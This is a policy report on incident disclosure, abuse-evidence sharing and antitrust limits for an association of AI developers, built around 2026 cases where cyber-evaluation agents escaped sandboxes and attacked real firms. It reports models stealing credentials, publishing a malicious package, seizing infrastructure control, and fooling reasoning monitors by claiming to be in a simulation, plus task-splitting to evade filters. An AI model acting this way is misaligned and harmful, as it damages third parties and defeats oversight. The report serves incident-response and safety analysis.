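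Corrections should go to everyone who received the original notice, with a date and an explanation of what changed. OpenAI (2026) added dated updates to its public notice about the Hugging Face attack, so readers could see what the company had learned since. When the embargo ends, the developer should publish a summary, and the association should check that it has.

### What to put in a notice

A notice to members is useful if they can tell from it what to check that day. It should include the model and version, the type of system involved, the safeguards that were switched off, and the dates when the incident began and when someone detected it. It should also include how the developer discovered the incident and whether the danger continues. The developer should label anything it has only inferred.

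The notice should leave out passwords, customers' personal data and working attack code that recipients don't need. It should name a victim only if the victim agrees or the recipients need the name to stop further harm. It should also leave out prices, customer lists and release plans.

A public notice can omit more technical detail, but it still needs facts that outsiders can check. In August, Irregular, the company whose tests led to the 2026 breaches, published *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It described the scenario that had gone wrong in some detail but did not say how many incidents had occurred. It also described the public disclosures as the same underlying issue and "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does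 not make several incidents one. He also pointed out that the account gave no dates, named no one responsible for the fixes and gave outsiders no way to verify them.

In the most serious case, a fictional target had the same name as a real website. Irregular's possible explanations were human oversight, the obscurity of the real site, and the possibility that someone creates such a site after a test has been designed. Woodward noted that rechecking names before each test would directly address only the last of these. If a notice doesn't identify the cause, other evaluators can't tell which precaution they need.

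The UK's AI Security Institute did better when its own tests went wrong that summer. According to The Record, it named the models, described the number and nature of the incidents, said when it detected them and promised an independent review. It also explained that monitoring had flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Other evaluators could start monitoring for the same signal.

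### Four developers and one evaluator

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all used Irregular to test how well their models could carry out cyberattacks. Irregular gave the models capture-the-flag exercises in environments that should have been sealed, but some had a live internet connection. The models then attacked real organisations.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the incidents to May. That fits Google's breaches, but Anthropic has found earlier breaches.

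| Developer | Date of the breaches | How it learned of them | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in January, others from April | Its own review, which found three by 24 July and the January case in August | 30 July; the January case in September |
| OpenAI | Not published | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not published | Irregular told it in late July | 5 August |
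| Google | May | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the other incident, a third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

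The press influenced when two of the other companies disclosed their incidents. Meta made its statement on the day The Information reported the breach, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reports that Meta had learned of the breach from Irregular and that it promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. Google disclosed its case more than six weeks after Meta, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

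Google said Gemini had done no damage and had stopped when it identified the systems as real, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to find flaws in its systems and pays them for it. The comparison is weak because none of the three firms had invited Google. Gemini had guessed a password to enter one and used exposed credentials to enter the other two. Google also declined to say which version of Gemini was involved, so outsiders could not compare its account with the other developers'.

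Irregular's August account made Google's silence harder to notice. It said Irregular had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" before publishing, but Google had not yet commented. Irregular later confirmed that it had told all the relevant developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Anyone who relied on the August account would have concluded that three developers were affected. An embargo with a fixed end date would have avoided this by letting Irregular publish the full number of developers without waiting for each customer to comment.

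### What an early notice could have prevented

Better monitoring would have prevented more of these breaches than any sharing rule. Faster sharing in July could not have prevented breaches that had already happened. A warning to Irregular's other customers after the January breach might have led them to check its environments before Gemini's tests in May, but nobody noticed that breach at the time. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions either.

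A notice in late July could still have helped. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on Thursday 23 July, when it first suspected a problem, and told Irregular on Monday 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on Wednesday 29 July. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours would have cut those six days to two or three at most. It isn't publicly known whether other developers' models were still running in the faulty environment during that time.

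The UK's AI Security Institute started a separate cyber evaluation on 25 July, the day after Anthropic identified its three incidents. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave the models internet access and told them which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the rest of the internet. In 19 events, models went beyond what the institute had authorised, and it later named the missing instructions as a possible cause. In one test run, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project.

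Anthropic's prompts had also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. If Anthropic had warned evaluators on 24 July to spell out such limits, the warning could have reached the institute a day before its test began. The Forum's agreement then covered only member companies, so the warning would have needed a channel that included evaluators. Clearer instructions might not have stopped the models.

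The British case also shows why developers need to compare their findings after an incident. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token, a kind of digital key, that another company's agent had left in public view. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of detecting the activity on 28 July, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. OpenAI published its account the next day.

Constantin argues that the Irregular cases were mostly a supplier's failure and that separate announcements made them look like four developers losing control of four models. A joint notice on 30 July would have made the common cause clear. But the models' behaviour mattered too. In July, Anthropic said the breaches were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude appeared to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, after more detailed tests, it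 withdrew the strong claim about what Claude believed. It concluded that its models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their task.

Anthropic attributed the mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Its first notice was still worth publishing because it gave other developers specific dates and behaviour to investigate. The correction added the useful finding that monitors reading a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

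### The Medicare portal

In another case, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

OpenAI may have needed some of that time to establish what the agent had done, but it could have warned the site's owner without a complete explanation. The deadlines above would have required it to send the owner a brief notice within 24 hours of having good reason to believe that the agent had entered the site. A confidential message to other developers would not have met this duty, because they could not secure the portal or check its records. An association could prepare for such cases by keeping an up-to-date list of government security contacts in every country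 where its members' products operate.

The Australian government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). It accepted the 18 recommendations of a government review. One was to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, when AI systems behave in ways their developers did not intend or when agents cause cyber incidents.

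### What the law requires

The main reporting duties come from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Australia has only announced its plans.

| Place | Main duty to report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
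| New York | Report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| European Union | Report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | Applies since August 2025; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Australia | Notify the government "rapidly" | Announced on 10 November 2026; no draft law, deadline or definition of an incident at that point |

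California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, bodily injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. Most of the Irregular breaches would probably not qualify, even though models entered real companies' systems and took credentials. An association could require members to disclose such breaches without waiting for lawmakers to broaden the definition.

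Members also need to know which deadline comes first. A company could have to report the same incident to California, New York and the European Union, each with its own definition of an incident and its own form. The association could give members a common template for the basic facts, but each company would remain responsible for its own legal reports.

### Why companies stay silent

Legal liability can discourage companies from reporting breaches, as well as from testing each other's models. The Record noted that the Irregular breaches could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. After the Hugging Face attack, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve relevant documents.

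Companies also delay disclosure to protect their reputations, especially when they don't know whether competitors have had the same problem. The first company to disclose attracts the attention, and one that waits may never have to explain itself. If several members have the same problem, they can remove the advantage of waiting by publishing on the same date. Security can justify some delay, but only until the developer has fixed the flaw, and it never justifies keeping the news from the victim.

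Australia is considering a legal protection called limited use, which would restrict how authorities could use a company's voluntary disclosures in enforcement action against it. In October, a parliamentary committee recommended expanding this protection. The government's November announcement did not mention it, but the government had accepted the review's recommendation to explore something similar.

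Limited-use protection might have encouraged OpenAI to contact Australia sooner, if fear of enforcement contributed to the delay. It would have made less difference in Google's case, since Google had already told the authorities and withheld the news only from the public. It also wouldn't necessarily stop a victim from suing. To avoid rewarding concealment, lawmakers could limit the protection to companies that report truthfully and on time, and let authorities bring a case using evidence they find independently.

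Employees who report their own company need a different protection, because they risk their jobs. California's law forbids developers from retaliating against employees with safety responsibilities who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An association could extend these protections by contract to employees of every member and its evaluators, wherever they work, and let them report directly to the association's staff, who would need permission to pass reports to an authority without first asking the company concerned.

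## Tracing abuse across companies

A user banned by one developer can open an account with another, which won't know about the ban unless the companies share evidence. Online platforms already share evidence about child abuse and terrorist material, and three AI developers have reportedly begun to do the same against competitors who copy their models. Nobody had such a system ready when Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence, but they did not compare it until four days after Hugging Face's public notice.

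### What developers can trace

| Evidence | What it can link | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as an email address or phone number | Accounts that one person opened at several companies | The abuser may have stolen or rented the account |
| Payment and network data | Accounts that share a card or an internet address | Offices, universities and resellers put many people behind one address or card |
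| Patterns of prompts | Accounts that run the same script or pursue the same unusual goal | Security researchers send similar prompts, and an abuser can reword them |
| An agent's actions | An attack on a victim and the system that launched it | Many attackers use the same public tools and other people's passwords |

The first three kinds of evidence are in the developer's records. An agent's actions also leave traces with the victim and with any outside service the agent used, so a developer may need their help to find out what its own model did.

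One kind of evidence is rarely enough to link two accounts. Accounts that share an internet address might belong to different students in the same building. If they also share a payment card and send the same long, unusual prompt, coincidence is much less likely.

### From detection to appeal

Tracing starts when a company detects suspicious activity on its own service and investigates it. If it confirms abuse, it can share an indicator, which is a piece of data other companies can search for, such as a payment identifier, a server name or the wording of a scripted prompt. The indicator should include the type of abuse, the company's confidence, the date and an expiry date. The dates matter because internet addresses are reassigned and people recover stolen accounts.

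A match in a second company's records identifies an account to investigate. A human reviewer should then check whether the account has broken that company's own rules, since the same person may be using one service for an attack and another for homework.

The reviewer can watch the account, ask for proof of identity, block certain requests or ban the user. If someone is in danger, the company should also warn the victim or the police. A quick ban limits the damage but alerts the abuser, who may move elsewhere before investigators find the other accounts. In the espionage case described below, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, while it was still working out how large the operation was.

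A banned user needs the same explanation and independent appeal as an applicant who is refused trusted access. If the appeal shows that the indicator was wrong, the company has to tell whoever supplied it and everyone else who received it. An association can make this possible by recording who received each indicator.

### Tasks split across several models

An abuser might spread an attack across several companies by asking one company's model to list the software on a target's network, another's to explain a known flaw in that software, and a third's to write a script that copies files. Each company sees a request that a system administrator could have made.

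Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested a version of this idea in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that refused less. In some tests, a person divided the task. In others, the weak model wrote harmless questions for the strong model and used the answers to complete the original task. The pairs produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets much more often than either model alone.

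This result is a problem for an association because the strong model never has to produce anything harmful, so its developer may have nothing to flag and no indicator to share. If the weak model is an open-weight model running on the abuser's own computer, no company has a record of the harmful part either.

Evidence from real attacks has since appeared, but each case comes from a single company. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers divided their work among many copies of Anthropic's Claude. In the Hugging Face attack, agents running on two OpenAI models passed each other stolen credentials, and one agent used a credential from their shared message board to read ten protected rows of data. We can't tell from either case how often abusers spread a task over several companies. This kind of abuse is also the hardest to count, because each developer sees only its own part.

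### Sharing evidence of distillation

A distillation attack, in which a competitor trains its model on the answers of another company's model, takes a huge number of queries. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect such attempts by Chinese competitors. Its sources were unnamed people who knew about the arrangement.

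The scale of abuse gives companies a reason to share evidence. Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) described Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions. That averages roughly 670 interactions per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. A company can detect the operation by linking the accounts, and evidence from a second company can supply links that the first one lacks.

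What the companies exchange is less clear. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists cyber-threat indicators, but not distillation, among the threats that members may share information about. Payment data, network addresses and prompt patterns would be the obvious candidates. Without a published list, outsiders can't tell whether the companies share data about individual customers or only descriptions of the method.

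Distillation threatens the companies' income, and the Forum argues that it also threatens safety. Meserole told Congress that training on a stronger model's answers transfers its capabilities without its safeguards. If the new model's developer then releases it openly, anyone can use those capabilities without a company monitoring them. He also warned that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their AI programmes, and that state-linked attackers could then use the results against the United States.

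Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023 and now leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious about how much distillation matters. She thinks there is strong public evidence that Chinese companies do it, but not of how much it helps them. It supplies training data for one part of a longer process and cannot copy a model outright. Chinese developers also innovate, and other forms of theft may matter at least as much. She warns that measures against distillation can catch legitimate customers. Academics routinely use model outputs in research, and companies generally accept this if the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor.

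The sharing probably serves both purposes, but the commercial benefit is more certain. A company loses money when a rival copies its model's skill at writing advertisements, although this endangers nobody. The public has more at stake when the copied skill is finding software flaws. An association could reserve its safety channel for distillation that targets high-risk capabilities and leave the rest to each company's lawyers. Toner favors improving threat sharing and misuse monitoring in general, which would help against both copying and more dangerous abuse.

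### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

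The human operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks. They told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude searched networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per attack.

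Each of the group's tasks looked legitimate in isolation, so a filter that checks one request at a time would have missed the pattern. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The speed was also revealing, since the group sent thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second. Anthropic first published a rate of thousands per second and corrected it the next day.

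Anthropic investigated the campaign for ten days. It banned accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also notified industry partners, but didn't name them or say whether they included OpenAI and Google. The public learned of the campaign on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic detected it.

Other developers could learn the method from the public report, but they could not use it to search for the same people because it contains no account details, internet addresses or server names. It also doesn't set out the evidence for blaming a Chinese state group. The developer that published it may have shared some of this privately with the authorities and partners. Publishing these details would also have shown the attackers which traces to avoid.

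Anthropic could see only how GTG-1002 used Claude. It thought the campaign probably reflected how attackers use other leading models, but it could not check whether the group had accounts elsewhere. The group's tools would have been weak indicators, because most were standard open-source programs that security testers also use.

Different names for the same attacker could also cause confusion. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware research, has an entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that also links to a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse and lists 37 of Anthropic's actor labels for that report. If every developer keeps its own list, the association needs a common key to match the names, or two companies could investigate the same group without realising it.

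### Who attacked Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face posed a different problem, because no customer was behind it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the test environment and went looking on Hugging Face for the answers to their test.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's agents reach the public internet |
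| 11 to 13 | They break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who or which model was responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 | The two companies match their evidence |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were responsible |

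These dates come from OpenAI's technical report. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's first contact to 16 July, based on a talk the company gave in August. Either way, attribution came nine days after the break-in began and four days after the victim's notice.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, apparently using a framework built for security research. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its detailed record of the agents' actions did not identify the model or its operator, and the company could not tell whether the attacker had jailbroken a commercial model or run an open-weight one.

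OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in someone else's account on an outside service. When it asked Hugging Face to replace them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two because the attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Together, these matches were much stronger evidence of the connection than the agents' general behaviour.

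A confidential exchange could have saved several days. Hugging Face could have sent the server name to every large developer and asked whose it was, and OpenAI could have answered by searching its own systems. OpenAI's report doesn't give the date Hugging Face found the name, so the exact number of days is uncertain. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but OpenAI's agents were still active. On 19 July they gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which identifying the server earlier might have prevented.

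OpenAI also had chances to act without outside help. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to a hacking evaluation and found the agents' improvised message board, but on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. A shared indicator would not have helped in this case, because OpenAI had already linked the activity to its own test and let it continue.

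METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour independently. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The account of how OpenAI and Hugging Face established responsibility a week later therefore comes mainly from their own publications.

Even Hugging Face's later reconstruction got part of the attribution wrong, linking the attack to the makers of the tests that the agents were trying to solve. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected this on 30 July. ExploitGym's maintainers had taken no part in OpenAI's test, and an unknown third party had set up the outside system that carried the name CyberGym. A shared indicator based on either name could have cast suspicion on innocent people.

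The agents' use of stolen credentials created a similar risk. The agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with one another. OpenAI (2026) also identified four accounts, on four other services, that the agents had entered during the incident. If Hugging Face had circulated these accounts as a blocklist, other companies might have banned the victims.

### How other industries match abuse

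The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, launched a system called Lantern in 2023. Its members share "signals" such as web addresses, account details and hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which lets companies recognise a known image without sending it to one another.

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 31 enrolled companies, of which three are financial institutions. They shared 983,602 signals that year:

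| Type of signal | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 58% |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 38% |
| Keywords and generative AI prompts | 32,729 | 3% |
| Account information | 6,941 | 0.7% |

The companies took action against 31,504 accounts in 2025. The Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* gives a total of 164,575 since the launch. The year 2025 therefore accounted for nearly half of all signals but less than a fifth of account actions. The two totals may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that more signals do not automatically lead to more enforcement. Meserole makes a related point about AI threats, arguing that a sharing channel should favour information recipients can act on over volume.

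BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, assessed Lantern when it had ten participants. BSR noted that signals can include a person's name, date of birth, gender and contact details. Participants are expected to review each signal by hand and find a breach of their own rules before they act. But BSR warned that companies without enough staff might share or act on signals without this review. The Tech Coalition's report lists several companies, including Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom, that were not yet contributing regularly.

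The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a hash database for terrorist and violent extremist material. In 2024 the database covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts (GIFCT, 2025). GIFCT also has a procedure for alerting members when an attack has a significant online element, such as a video of the violence. It used the procedure seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025 (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026). GIFCT revised the procedure in 2025, which may partly explain the increase.

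A hash database can spread mistakes without anyone noticing, because people who see only the hash can't judge whether the original was propaganda, a news report or evidence of a war crime. A GIFCT working group reviewed what belongs in the database. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says that an outside research consortium recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT planned to carry out these recommendations during 2025.

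AI developers can copy the procedures more easily than the technology. A known abuse image is unlawful wherever it appears, and its fingerprint helps identify reposted copies. But a harmful prompt is easy to reword, and the same words may come from a criminal or a security researcher. The small number of prompts and accounts in Lantern suggests that even an established system deals mostly with files and links.

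Some AI developers also share evidence about fraud. The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* reports that eleven companies agreed to exchange scam signals, including fraudulent web addresses and AI-generated media, through the Global Signal Exchange. Five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed, all except Anthropic. An association could build on this agreement for scams and reserve its own channel for rarer, more severe abuse.

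### Why most matches may be false

**Illustration, with invented numbers.** A company has 10 million accounts, and 100 belong to serious abusers. Its detector catches 95% of abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

abusers flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95

innocent users flagged = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts belongs to an abuser, even though the detector sounds very accurate. At ten minutes per account, reviewing every flagged account would take about 1,700 hours.

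Now suppose that all these people also use a second company, which can match every account and has a detector of the same quality. The companies act only if both detectors flag the same person:

abusers flagged twice = 95 × 0.95 ≈ 90

innocent users flagged twice = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

The second check removes almost all the false flags and misses only about five more abusers. Reviewers could examine the remaining 100 accounts in about 17 hours.

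This result depends on the second detector making its mistakes independently of the first. A user flagged for harmless security research at one company will probably look suspicious at the other too. Developers may also train their detectors on similar examples, or on each other's shared indicators. If the second detector flags 20% of the innocent people the first one flagged, 2,000 of them remain flagged.

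The companies also can't match every account. Careful abusers are harder to match than ordinary customers, who may use the same email address everywhere, because they use a new address, card and network at each company. If the companies can match 30% of innocent users but only 5% of abusers, and their detectors are independent, they would find four or five abusers and three innocent people.

| Situation | Abusers flagged | Innocent users flagged |
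|---|---|---|
| One company alone | 95 | About 10,000 |
| All accounts matched, independent detectors | About 90 | 10 |
| All accounts matched, detectors share many mistakes | About 90 | About 2,000 |
| Few abusers matched, independent detectors | 4 or 5 | 3 |

The calculation also assumes that abusers misbehave at both companies. Someone who splits a task between the companies may do nothing suspicious at the second, so a rule requiring two flags would let that person continue. For severe threats, a company should investigate strong evidence from a single source, even though more of these investigations will involve innocent people.

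An association can measure the problem by asking members to report how many matches their reviewers confirmed and how many bans users overturned on appeal. Each indicator also needs a record of its origin. Otherwise, if three companies pass on one company's mistake, a fourth could take it for confirmation from three independent sources.

### Privacy and wrongful bans

People tell AI models about their health, work and private lives, so sharing a conversation can reveal far more than sharing an image's fingerprint. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for sharing personal data, to share no more than it needs to, and generally to tell people how it uses their data. It also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone.

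Hashing email addresses reduces what leaks if someone steals the list, but it doesn't make the data anonymous, because another company with the same address can still recognise the person. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two companies compare lists and learn only which entries they have in common. This protects everyone who appears on just one list, but it can't establish whether a person on both lists did anything wrong.

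Members could start by sharing methods, server names and descriptions of prompts. They should share account details only for severe abuse that a reviewer has confirmed, and a full conversation only if nothing less would explain the danger. Fixed deletion dates would prevent the association from building a permanent file on people its members once suspected.

A wrongful ban does more harm when more companies act on it. A researcher banned by one company can still use another's model, but could lose their job if the ban spreads to every leading developer. The customer vetting described earlier could reduce mistakes if members tell one another, with the user's permission, that someone is an approved security tester. Each company should still decide for itself whether to ban a user, because a joint ban carries the same legal risk as a joint refusal of trusted access.

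### What open-weight models put out of reach

An abuser who loses access to every member's service can continue on a downloaded open-weight model. No company receives those prompts, so members have nothing to flag or match.

Investigators can still trace what a downloaded model does to other people's systems. The model needs computing power, and an attack needs internet connections, stolen credentials and places to store data. In the Hugging Face case, the decisive evidence included a server name and an account on an outside storage service. The agents also passed data through public paste sites and screenshot services, whose operators may keep records.

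An association of model developers alone would receive little of this evidence. It would need contacts at cloud hosts, code repositories and security companies, and a way for victims to ask for help. Lantern set a useful precedent by including financial institutions, because a payment may be easier to trace than a prompt. The wider group would hold more personal data and have more people who could leak it, so most participants should receive only the indicators they can check against their own records.

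## What competition law lets rivals agree

Competition law applies to everything an association of AI developers does, because its members are competitors. In the United States and the European Union, rivals can usually warn one another about a jailbreak or use the same test. If they agree on when to release their models or how fast to do research, they risk heavy penalties, even if they want to prevent a disaster. Blocklists, shared standards and joint access rules fall between these extremes, and their legality can depend on small differences in how members arrange them.

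### Section 1 of the US Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the oldest US federal antitrust law, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight.

Competition law's ban on anticompetitive agreements does not apply to a developer that decides on its own to hold back a model for a year, but three developers that promise one another to do so may break it. A court can infer the promise from messages, meetings and later behaviour, even if they sign nothing. An association makes an agreement easier to prove, because a rule that members vote for is plainly an agreement among them.

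Courts condemn some agreements "per se", without asking what effect they had. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers, rig bids, and limit output when the only purpose is to reduce competition. Companies cannot defend such an agreement by showing that their prices were fair or their motives good.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. The party bringing the case must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies can then show that it also helps competition. If they succeed, the other side can still win by proving that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

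Safety does not automatically count as a benefit under this test. A common safety test can help competition by letting customers compare products, but if rivals agree to compete less so that fewer accidents happen, the benefit is safety rather than competition. Antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) disagreed about how this applies to AI. One argued that courts may have no power to offset lost competition with safety gains, while another thought that the ordinary rule of reason could accommodate legitimate cooperation. Both views leave room for shared tests and warnings, but the disagreement matters when the safety gain comes directly from holding products back.

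The Justice Department can prosecute the worst agreements as crimes, and individuals can go to prison. Customers and competitors can also sue for three times their losses. An association therefore needs to consider how a judge would see its rules, even if the current administration supports them.

### Article 101 of the EU Treaty

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and other coordinated behaviour if they restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Its examples include agreements that limit "technical development". An agreement to slow AI research would therefore come close to that example.

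Some agreements are so likely to harm competition that the European Commission, which enforces the article, does not have to prove their effects. Lawyers call these "restrictions by object". For other agreements, the Commission has to show an actual or likely effect on competition.

Article 101 has an exception for agreements with shared benefits. Companies that rely on it must prove all four of these conditions:

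- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
- The companies cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The European test has a more obvious place for a safety argument than the American test, because even a restriction by object can in principle qualify for an exemption. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, wider benefits such as less pollution can count if consumers in the affected market share in them. AI developers could argue that their customers also benefit when nobody uses a model to attack a hospital. But they would have to estimate that benefit and show that companies acting separately could not have achieved it.

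An association that included nearly all the leading developers would find it hard to meet the fourth condition. If every member followed the same timetable, customers would have few comparable models to choose from. Members would need to keep competing on price, quality and other features.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An American developer that sells in Europe has to comply with both US and EU competition law, and approval from a US agency does not protect it from the Commission.

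### A safety argument that failed

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a professional society's ethics code that barred engineers from discussing prices until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, so an association cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable.

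This is the most awkward precedent for developers who want to slow down together, because they also argue that competition causes the danger. The danger from AI may be much greater than that from a badly built bridge, but the Court refused to make an exception for work that significantly affects public safety.

The court order also barred the society from publishing any official opinion or guideline that implied competitive bidding was unethical. An association therefore can't make a restriction lawful just by calling it guidance.

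The ruling left room for narrower rules. The society could ask the trial court to allow a guideline aimed at deceptively low bids, and the Supreme Court accepted that some ethical rules promote competition. Individual engineers could also refuse to compete on price. Quinn (1980), in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, explained that the ruling only stopped the society from forbidding bids and did not require anyone to bid. By analogy, an AI association could probably ban false safety claims. Any member could choose to release its models slowly, but the association could not forbid the others to release theirs sooner.

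### When members misuse a safety standard

A safety standard can also shut out a competitor. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) arose from a vote on the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association publishes and many governments adopt as law. A manufacturer wanted the code to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. Competitors that made steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and group leaders directed them by walkie-talkie. The proposal lost 394 to 390.

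The steel companies had not broken the association's rules, and the jury found that the largest of them, Allied Tube, had acted partly because it believed plastic was unsafe. The jury still awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which the law triples. Allied Tube claimed the protection that US law gives to people who lobby the government. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because companies with a financial interest had taken part in the decision instead of just trying to persuade an independent body.

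The judgment forbids companies from packing a standards body with voters who share their commercial interest. Safety standards can still be lawful if they rest on objective expert judgement and the body has procedures to prevent bias. Companies with a stake in the outcome may argue their case before the body if their evidence is accurate. They may also lobby the government together for a law, even one that hurts their competitors. AI developers can therefore jointly ask Congress to require a delay that they could not impose by private agreement without legal risk.

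According to a footnote in the judgment, courts examine joint efforts to enforce a private standard more strictly than an agreement on the standard itself. The footnote cites *Radiant Burners* (1961), in which a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had tested its burner unfairly and that utilities had then refused to supply gas for burners without the association's seal. The Court let the claim go ahead. Cloud companies that agreed to host only models certified by an AI association could face a similar claim.

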